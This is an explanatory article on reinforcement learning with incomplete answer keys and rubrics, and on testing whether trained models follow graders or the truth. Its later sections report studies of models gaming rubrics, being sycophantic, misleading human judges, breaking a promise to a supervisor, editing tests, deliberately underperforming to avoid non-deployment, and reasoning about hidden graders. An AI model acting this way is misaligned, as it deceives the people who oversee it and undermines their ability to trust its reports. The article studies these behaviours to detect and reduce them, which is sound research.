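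| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Banana, tomato, strawberry | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Banana, tomato, grape | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten guesses that include all three | 3/10 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

F1 rewards a fuller answer and penalizes padding only slightly. The response that includes "strawberry" contains a false statement but still earns more than "banana" alone. Ten guesses earn nearly as much as one correct answer and far more than one wrong answer, so a policy certain that ten guesses would cover the key would do better to list all ten than to give one answer it was only 90% sure of. In practice, the trained 7-billion-parameter model didn't do this and gave an average of 1.51 answers per question.

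The policy is now rewarded for matching the set of answers in the key, which can still differ from the set of true answers. Suppose "banana" is certain to be in the key but "tomato" is not. If both are there, adding "tomato" raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. If only "banana" is there, adding "tomato" lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. Adding "tomato" therefore raises expected F1 only if it is more likely than not to be in the key, no matter how certain the policy is that tomatoes are berries. As a result, a policy trained on incomplete keys can learn to leave out true answers.

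On four sets of questions that require several linked facts, the 7-billion-parameter A²SEARCH model had an average F1 of 48.4%, compared with 46.2% for ReSearch-32B, a model more than four times as large. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a model of the same size as A²SEARCH on the same questions with the original one-answer keys, and it scored 44.4%. Studies of grader errors have lacked an experiment that varies only how complete the keys are, and this comparison comes close to one. But the prompt and the number of answers allowed also changed, so the longer keys may not account for the whole four-point gain.

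Another comparison suggests that adding alternative answers is especially useful for hard questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on AmbigQA, a dataset in which people wrote the alternative answers, mostly for simpler questions. The model scored 47.5% on the AmbigQA test but only 31.1% on the four harder sets. A²SEARCH scored 48.1% on the AmbigQA test without training on that dataset.

### Requiring several answers

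Puri and colleagues fix the number of answers instead of leaving it to the policy. They prompt the model for exactly K different answers, and the reward is the number of answers that are in the key. If two answers are the same, the reward for the whole response is zero.

This reward counteracts narrowing even when the key has only one entry. The expected reward for a list is the sum of k(y) over its entries, where k(y) is the probability that the writer stored answer y. The list with the highest expected reward therefore contains the K answers the writer was most likely to store. For the berry question with K = 3, these are "strawberry", "banana" and "tomato", which earn 0.9, while the list of three true berries earns only 0.6. The policy keeps "banana" and "tomato", two true answers that an ordinary reward would have pushed it to drop, but the popular mistake "strawberry" stays at the top.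 A fixed K also forces the policy to add wrong answers when a question has fewer than K right ones.

Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets. DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and a list of plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA-Modified has one reference answer per question, but the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. MBPP contains short programming tasks, and its tests accept any program that works. The researchers used K = 3 for all three datasets.

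The table shows the results on DDXPlus. *Coverage* is the share of the model's three answers that are in the key, not the share of the key that the model found.

| Training | How the model gave three answers | Coverage | First-answer accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Three separate responses | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| One answer | One response listing three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
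| Three answers | One response listing three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

Training for three answers raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79, while first-answer accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. (When the answers come from separate responses, the "first" is one chosen at random.) The set reward probably didn't cause the drop, because accuracy was also 0.42 when the single-answer model had to list three diagnoses. Part of the cause may be that a model listing three diagnoses in one response spends less reasoning on each. Training for three answers didn't reverse the loss. The reward doesn't encourage the policy to put the best diagnosis first, since "tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis" earns the same as "bronchitis, pneumonia, tuberculosis".

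First-answer accuracy and coverage must count different things as correct. If only 42% of first answers were in the key, about 98% of the other answers would have to be in it for coverage to reach 0.79. First-answer accuracy may count only a match with one leading diagnosis. The size of the coverage gain is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation on 5,000 questions, Puri and colleagues report a coverage of 0.68 for K = 3, almost the same as the 0.67 from asking the single-answer model for a list.

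First-answer accuracy did not fall on the other datasets. It was 0.19 for both models on HotpotQA-Modified and rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on MBPP. A builder who needs both a good list and a good first answer could give the first answer extra weight, though Puri and colleagues didn't test this.

Even long answer keys can omit plausible answers. In one DDXPlus example, the patient was coughing up blood and had chest pain, breathlessness and fever. The key listed nine conditions, including acid reflux, but not pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), a plausible cause of these symptoms and the trained model's first answer.

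### Scoring with a rubric

Some tasks have no short answer to list. A reply to a patient's question can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but confusing. A rubric breaks the judgment into criteria, each with a weight, and a model judge decides which ones the response meets. The reward is then

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that ordinary RLVR is a special case of rubric-based rewards with a single criterion, "matches the reference". They had a language model use each question's reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. In their prompt for medical questions, they describe the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive" and tell the model to use it only as guidance.

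A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on health questions and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 31.7% when the judge in training compared responses directly with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric based on the reference to give one overall rating instead of adding up weights. Rubrics written without the reference gave 32.0%, so the reference was useful even though it only guided the writing of the rubric.

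Details of a reference answer can become requirements even when the reference is described as incomplete. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should get in the first four hours to correct severely acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference recommends starting cautiously with about 150, and the rubric made "about 150" an essential criterion. With the weights they used for summed scores, a response that recommended a different but defensible dose and met every other criterion would earn 0.81 instead of 1. A one-answer key would give it 0, but even with the rubric, GRPO would still favor an otherwise identical response with the reference's dose. *RubricHub* (2026) ties its criteria more closely to the reference, which its prompt calls "authoritative context", and penalizes responses that don't match the reference's quality.

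The main new danger is that the policy learns to meet the criteria while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rubrics from *RubricHub*. One version used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A typical error was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion.

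A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the original model to the medical model trained with the stronger judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

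The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The policy could raise its reward by writing more, just as a pupil could earn full marks on the glacier question by listing enough minor points. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations. They also trained each version only once and used models rather than doctors as the final judges. Still, a reward meant to broaden what counts as a good answer seems to have made the answers less accurate.

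Adding penalties for errors is an obvious response, but researchers disagree about how practical it is. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that when a question has many correct answers, the mistakes are easier to list than the correct answers. Mahmoud and colleagues think it is harder to list all the ways an answer can go wrong. Both can be right, because the berry question has a few tempting mistakes, such as "strawberry" and "raspberry", while a page of medical advice can go wrong in many ways. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common mistakes, the model's score didn't change. They suspect the model that wrote the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter.

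### Testing a rubric against different good answers

A rubric can look complete until someone applies it to varied responses. In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One response uses formulas, while another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. A rubric that requires only correct totals accepts both, and its writer may not have considered whether it should.

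The opposite fault is requiring one method when several would work. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this as a common defect in rubrics. If a task asks for Python code to read a data file, a good rubric checks that the code reads the file correctly, not which library it uses.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests such a criterion by editing a good response that fails it so that it passes, then asking a judge whether the response has improved. One proposed criterion required two separate reasoning steps in an answer about prime numbers. A response had already justified its answer in one step, and splitting that step in two didn't make it better, so the method rejected the criterion. Similarly, if a rubric for the egg-laying question required the word "platypus", a judge who knows that echidnas lay eggs would see no improvement in changing a correct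 "echidna" to "platypus".

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops any criterion that the weaker model meets clearly more often. This removes many misleading criteria, but it also rewards the policy for resembling the stronger model. If the stronger model always answers "platypus" and the weaker one sometimes answers "echidna", a criterion that requires "platypus" is kept, even if "echidna" is also correct.

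A rubric can have a separate set of criteria for each route to a good answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal exams, recommends this for alternative solutions. It also recommends judging later steps against the candidate's earlier decision, so that the candidate doesn't lose marks repeatedly for one departure from the expected solution.

### Judging each answer on evidence

The remedy that takes the most work is to check whether each answer is true or does what the task requires, regardless of the answer key. A grader for the egg-laying question could look up the animal named in the response and accept "echidna" if it finds reliable evidence that echidnas lay eggs. Such a grader can accept correct answers that nobody listed, and it relies less on memorized facts than a judge that can't look anything up.

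Checking responses against evidence during training takes a lot of work because there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues checked 208,829 attempts before training. Their training run then scored about 3.2 million responses, with 16 for each of 49,938 questions in each of four passes. Checking all of those against evidence would have taken about 15 times as many checks. A builder can reduce this number by checking only answers that aren't in the key and saving each verdict, so that the key grows during training.

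On some tasks, a grader can check what an answer does. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications from a user's request. People and models listed the required behaviors for each task, such as a panel that opens after a click, without prescribing how to program them. An application scored 0 if its code was invalid, 0.1 if the code was valid but wouldn't run, and more than 0.2 if it ran, with the exact score depending on how many requirements it met and how serious the failures were. The model's pass rate on one benchmark rose by 14.4 points to 41.25%. The grader inferred much of the behavior from the code instead of clicking through the application, so it could still misjudge an unusual program.

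An evidence-based grader is meant to reward well-supported answers, which is closer to rewarding the truth than checking for an answer stored in the key. But if the grader accepts any page that mentions an animal and eggs together as proof that the animal lays eggs, the policy can learn to exploit that. Builders should therefore test the grader on false answers with plausible evidence.

### Rewards without a checker

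RLPR also avoids a strict checker, but it ties the policy more closely to the reference. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, and RLPR then replaces that answer with the reference. The reward is the average probability the policy assigns to the reference's tokens after the same reasoning. This works for any subject and needs no judge, but it depends on the exact wording of the reference.

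Suppose the reference answer is "platypus" (the probabilities here are invented). After reasoning that leads to "platypus", the policy might assign the reference a probability of 0.9. After reasoning that leads to "duck-billed platypus", it might assign the reference only 0.3, because it was about to write "duck-billed" first. A good equivalence checker would give both answers full credit. After reasoning that leads to "echidna", the policy might assign the reference 0.05, so it still learns to avoid answering "echidna".

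Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to loosen this tie. They add a small bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. Write r* for the average probability of the reference and r for that of the policy's answer, both after the same reasoning. The gap is d = r* − r, or 0 if the policy's answer is the more probable one. With their default settings,

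reward = 0.99 × r* + 0.01 × d

and the bonus term applies only if d is at most a tenth of r*. If r* is 0.8, the bonus can't exceed 0.0008.

The bonus doesn't raise the reward for "echidna". After reasoning that leads to "echidna", that answer is far more probable than "platypus", so d is 0 and the reward stays at about 0.05. DARL therefore allows different wordings of the reference, but not different correct answers. The evidence of greater diversity is also about wording. The researchers rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and found that DARL gave the new versions a higher probability than RLPR did.

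DARL averaged 9.5 points higher than RLPR on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, but only 1.3 points higher on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. The 9.5-point gain is surprising for such a small bonus. GRPO may amplify the bonus when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, because it divides by their standard deviation.

### Choosing a remedy

Changing the reward can come too late to recover correct answers that earlier training has removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models. In the version trained to reason, learning to imitate examples removed 62% of the variety on average, and reinforcement learning then restored a little. Models that skipped the imitation stage kept 93%. Some of the lost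 variety was wrong answers, so not all of the loss was harmful. But if the policy never answers "echidna", no reward can make that answer more likely. A builder should therefore sample the policy before extending the answer key, and may first need to add varied examples to the earlier training.

The right remedy also depends on how many correct answers the user needs. Someone who asks for an example of an egg-laying mammal needs only one, while a doctor considering possible diagnoses needs several.

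| Type of question | Suitable reward | What the policy may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | One reference answer and its aliases | To repeat consistent errors in the key |
| Several correct answers, but a small rewrite leaves one | Rewrite the question, then use one reference answer | Only the narrower skill |
| A few correct answers, any of which will do | A checked list, with full credit for any entry | To give the same entry every time |
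| An ambiguous question where the user needs every answer | A checked list and answer-level F1 | To omit true answers that the key probably lacks |
| Several plausible answers where the user wants options | A fixed number of different answers, with extra weight on the first if it matters | To fill the list with weak answers |
| Too many correct answers to list, but a clear rule | A judge that applies the rule and checks evidence | To exploit what the judge accepts as evidence |
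| A long answer with several qualities | A rubric tested on different good answers, with penalties for errors | To add material that meets criteria but makes the answer worse |
| A product whose behavior a program can test | Tests of the required behavior, not the method | To pass the tests while neglecting what they leave out |
| No dependable key, rule or evidence | Leave the question out of training | Nothing from this question, so the subject gets less practice |

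## Testing whether a trained model follows the grader or the truth

An ordinary test score can't show whether a model follows the truth or predicts the key, because both kinds of model give the same answers wherever the key is right. A tester can tell them apart by asking questions whose expected answer is false, or by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes. A false answer alone could be a mistake, but a mistake is a much weaker explanation if the model gives that answer only when it believes the grader will reward it.

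### Learning from the people behind the score

Models can learn the habits of the people who write their training data, even without reinforcement learning. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified who had written each example, and they could recognize the most productive writers. They often did worse on examples by people who had written none of the training data. Geva and colleagues therefore recommended that different people write the training and test sets. Their experiments do not show that a model will say something false because of the habits it learns.

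In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and traced part of it to the reward. People comparing two responses tended to prefer the one that matched their own views. Both people and the reward models that imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

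Reward models still have this weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested what happens when a user adds "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. The models gave in to the user on 11.7% to 86.9% of the questions they had judged correctly, depending on the model and the test. One model gave in on 75.6% of grade-school mathematics questions but 26.5% of a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. The researchers tried to remove the tendency by deleting the part of each model's internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement. This cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7%.

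Telling a grader to avoid sycophancy may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared responses under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward to its choices, with a separate weight for each kind of behavior, and sycophancy got a positive weight. Changing the reward to penalize sycophancy reduced sensitivity to users' stated opinions. The researchers could make this change because they could see the weight, whereas an answer key has no list of weights to inspect.

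More capable models may be worse in this respect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic. The survey attributes this to the larger models being better at working out what the user already believed, not to their knowing less.

Training can also make wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges accepted more wrong answers.

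These findings make it plausible that a policy could learn an examiner's preferences, but they come from settings that differ from training on an answer key. A sycophantic model can read the user's opinion in the prompt, and a persuasive model can influence a judge who reads its argument. A policy trained with a string-matching checker has only its rewards to learn from.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

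Højmark and colleagues tested directly whether models act on their beliefs about a grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, news stories, academic papers and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain behavior and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same task.

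The invented documents, about 4,600 for each authority, teach the model what the authorities prefer before it is tested. They never show a model acting on those preferences, so it can't copy the behavior from them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

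The second authority is there because beliefs about one party can spread to another. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one authority at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only that the grader likes something might likewise assume that users like it too. Setting the two authorities against each other removes that explanation. For a behavior f, the measure is

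gap = R(grader wants f, other authority opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, other authority wants f)

where R is the share of responses that show f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the experiments used choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. When the grader and users disagreed about how to build a list, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points. The method was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that version. That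 is plausible, but the result makes the sign of a small gap hard to interpret.

They then tested four stages of the training run that produced o3, all from before its safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more at the last stage than at the first, whichever authority opposed it. When neither authority was the grader, the gap between the two changed much less. The rise wasn't uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four original sets of tasks.

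In a test of honesty, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but to get the necessary permissions it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
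| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late model broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its word. On a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also much larger at the late stage.

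A gap in percentage points can mislead, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. For the coding styles, the researchers therefore used *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p. The gaps in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds, so the difference between the two stages is large in both percentage points and log-odds.

The late model may have followed the grader more because it remembered the documents better. Models from all four stages recalled the grader's preferences about equally well when asked directly, but the late model mentioned them more often while it worked. The rise in grader-following remained when Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, though on ten of the task sets this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early model's responses. The rise also remained when they compared reasoning of similar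 length. These checks covered coding style, not the promise test, so better recall may still account for part of the widening there.

Each reported rate comes from one trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other. The true variation is probably larger because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, but it would have to be far larger to produce a 78-point gap. A more serious limit is that the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. The finished o3 also went through safety training that these versions had not.

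Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. This training raised the average gap in favor of the grader on one coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that, although how much broader varied greatly.

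That result is about false positives, since the tests had rewarded solutions that didn't work. The experiment doesn't show whether false negatives also make a model more sensitive to its grader.

### When a model reasons about its grader

A model's written reasoning shows more directly whether it follows the grader or the truth, if that reasoning can be trusted. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, examines the same o3 training run. The paper uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation the prompt describes. For example, when given an impossible coding task, the model reasoned about whether "hidden tests" would catch its workaround.

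This reasoning became more common during training, both in tests of engineering skill and in tests of honesty and safety. In the latter, the model remarked that it was in such a test in 20.6% of responses, up from 2%, although it had not been trained on any tasks of that kind. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

In the test about falsified reports, reasoning about graders became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In another test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its developers from deploying it. The model talked about evaluation more over training in this version, but not in one where a low score would stop deployment. Its reasoning therefore depended on what it stood to gain or lose.

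Safety training had uneven effects. On the impossible coding task, reasoning about graders barely fell, from 62.1% of responses to 58.3%. In the test about falsified reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the quiz, reasoning about graders rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that even the large drop is ambiguous, because the model may have come to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

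Critics object that much of this reasoning is harmless, and that the concept of metagaming depends on whether the prompt's author considered grading "outside" the task. One author may want the model to ignore how its work will be judged, while another may expect it to work out what a good result would look like. The model has only the prompt's text, and trying to infer which the author wants already counts as metagaming.

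In one published transcript, for example, the model has to say whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The answer depends on who is asking and why, so it is hard to see how a model could answer sensibly without thinking about the evaluators.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede part of this. They write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", and on the test about falsified answers to a safety survey, misconduct showed no significant net change over training while this reasoning increased. They also looked for the malicious persona that other researchers had found in models trained to cheat, and found no sign of it. They worry that good behavior may depend on the model's belief that someone is checking. Such a model could behave badly when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is checking.

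The objection is strong for ordinary factual questions. A model that reasons "they probably want the platypus" does what any good listener does, and its answer is true. The same reasoning is a problem only when a model answers "strawberry" because "they probably want strawberry", even though it knows strawberries aren't botanical berries. Counting mentions of a grader wouldn't distinguish these cases, so a test has to check the answers themselves.

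Critics also distinguish fixed habits from the flexible pursuit of reward. A model may keep using a phrase that a grader once rewarded, even when a user asks it to stop, simply out of habit. The policies that switched languages to satisfy a biased grader could have learned that as a habit too. The experiment with opposite beliefs can tell the two apart, because a habit should not reverse when the model's belief about the grader does, and the late model's behavior on the promise test nearly reversed.

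The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens outside tests. OpenAI sampled real use and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. Critics add that current models are useful in everyday work, which would be surprising if they treated every request as an exam, and suggest that the behavior appears mainly in situations that look graded. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A test therefore has to include both prompts that look like exams and prompts that don't.

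### Telling the model that a wrong answer scores highest

The studies of o3 concern coding and honesty, not open questions with one reference answer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran a closer test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and told them that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong option. Choosing that option counted as *specification gaming*, which means scoring well by doing something unintended.

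This was one of eight situations in the study and, on average across the models, one of the three in which gaming was most common. In another, the model worked in customer service and could choose whether to send each customer a link for rating it. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for angry customers and for satisfied ones. That comparison is more informative than a count of missing links, since a model may also leave out the link by mistake.

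Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming increased in all four, by 32% to 170% of the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. The researchers note that the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat, which would exaggerate the increase.

The multiple-choice test doesn't settle whether training on answer keys makes models follow the grader. The prompt names the wrong answer that will score highest, whereas a model trained on an answer key has to guess it. A model might also take this as a hint about what the user wants. Explicitly telling the models not to exploit the grader reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely did it anyway, so instructions clearly matter. The developers of the four pairs of models also used different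 mixtures of questions and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rejecting valid answers.

### A direct test

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions with different answer keys. Each question needs a short, complete list of valid answers, such as the countries that border Switzerland, so that a checker can apply the full key without a judge. The checker should also accept every reasonable spelling and alias so that differences in wording don't affect the results.

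| Key used in training | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Every valid answer | What training does when the key has no gaps |
| Only the best-known valid answer | The effect of rejecting valid answers in a predictable way |
| One valid answer, chosen at random for each question | The effect of rejecting valid answers with no pattern to learn |
| One answer per question, including some popular mistakes | Whether the test can detect a model that has learned to give false answers |

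A copy trained with the complete key is an essential comparison, because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the grader is perfect. The copies should have the same number of training steps and responses per question. Since a complete key rewards more responses and may teach faster, the tester should also compare the copies at points in training where they are equally accurate on ordinary questions. Several runs with each key would show how much the results vary by chance.

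The trained models would then answer new questions of three kinds:

- Some have several valid answers, like the egg-laying question. The tester asks each one 30 times and counts the different valid answers.
- Some have a popular but false answer, such as "strawberry" for a botanical berry.
- Some have an outdated answer that many books still contain, such as nine for the number of planets in the solar system.

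For the second and third kinds, the starting model must already contain the relevant fact, because otherwise a false answer after training may only reflect its absence. The tester can check by asking the model directly, before and after training, whether a strawberry is a berry in the botanical sense. If the trained model still answers no but gives "strawberry" when asked for an example, it has kept the fact but stopped using it. If it now answers yes, training has damaged the knowledge.

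Every prompt should include a user with a reason to want the truth, such as someone writing a museum label. One version of the prompt leaves out any mention of grading. A second adds that a program will compare the answer with a key. A third describes the key as copied from a quiz book that repeats common mistakes, and a fourth describes it as corrected by experts. No version includes the expected answer, so the model has to work out what the grader would accept.

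The next table uses invented numbers to show what different models might do. The last three columns give the share of false answers on questions whose expected answer is false or outdated.

| Model | Different valid answers in 30 tries | No mention of grading | Key repeats common mistakes | Key corrected by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth and keeps its variety | 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
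| Has narrowed | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Predicts the key out of habit | 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Seeks reward | 2 | 10% | 80% | 5% |

Narrowing shows up only in the first column of numbers. A model that predicts the key gives more false answers whatever the prompt says about the grader. A reward-seeking model gives them when it expects the grader to reward them and stops when it expects the grader not to, even though the user wants the truth in both cases. Real models may combine these patterns. If false answers become more common whenever the prompt mentions grading, regardless of how it describes the key, the model has probably learned to predict a typical key rather than respond to the one described.

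The tester can blame gaps in the key for any of these patterns only if the pattern appears more often after training on one-answer keys than after training on complete keys. The most informative comparison is between the complete key and the key that lists only the best-known valid answer, since neither ever rewards a false answer. If training on the second key still produces more answers like "strawberry", the model has learned from true keys to say what an examiner would expect, and does so even when the examiner is wrong. If it only makes the model's answers less varied, the harm is limited to that loss of variety. Training on the key with random answers would show whether any effect depends on the examiner's preferences being predictable.

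Prompts are an easy way to run the test, but a capable model may recognize the conflict between user and grader as a trap. A tester who finds little or no reward-seeking should repeat the test with the method of Højmark and colleagues, which is to make two copies of each trained model and teach them opposite beliefs about what the grader and users want. Finding no effect in a small model would still be weak evidence about larger ones, which may know more about how developers train and grade them.

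The test needs many questions whose expected answers are false or outdated. Detecting a rise in false answers from 30% to 40% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 350 independent questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces this number somewhat. Asking a few questions many times is a poor substitute because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

A builder who has already trained a model and can't afford new runs can still test the versions from before and after training on these questions. If the trained model gives false answers that the earlier version avoided, that is reason enough to examine the key before training further. The comparison can't show whether gaps in the key caused the change, because other parts of the training could also have caused it.
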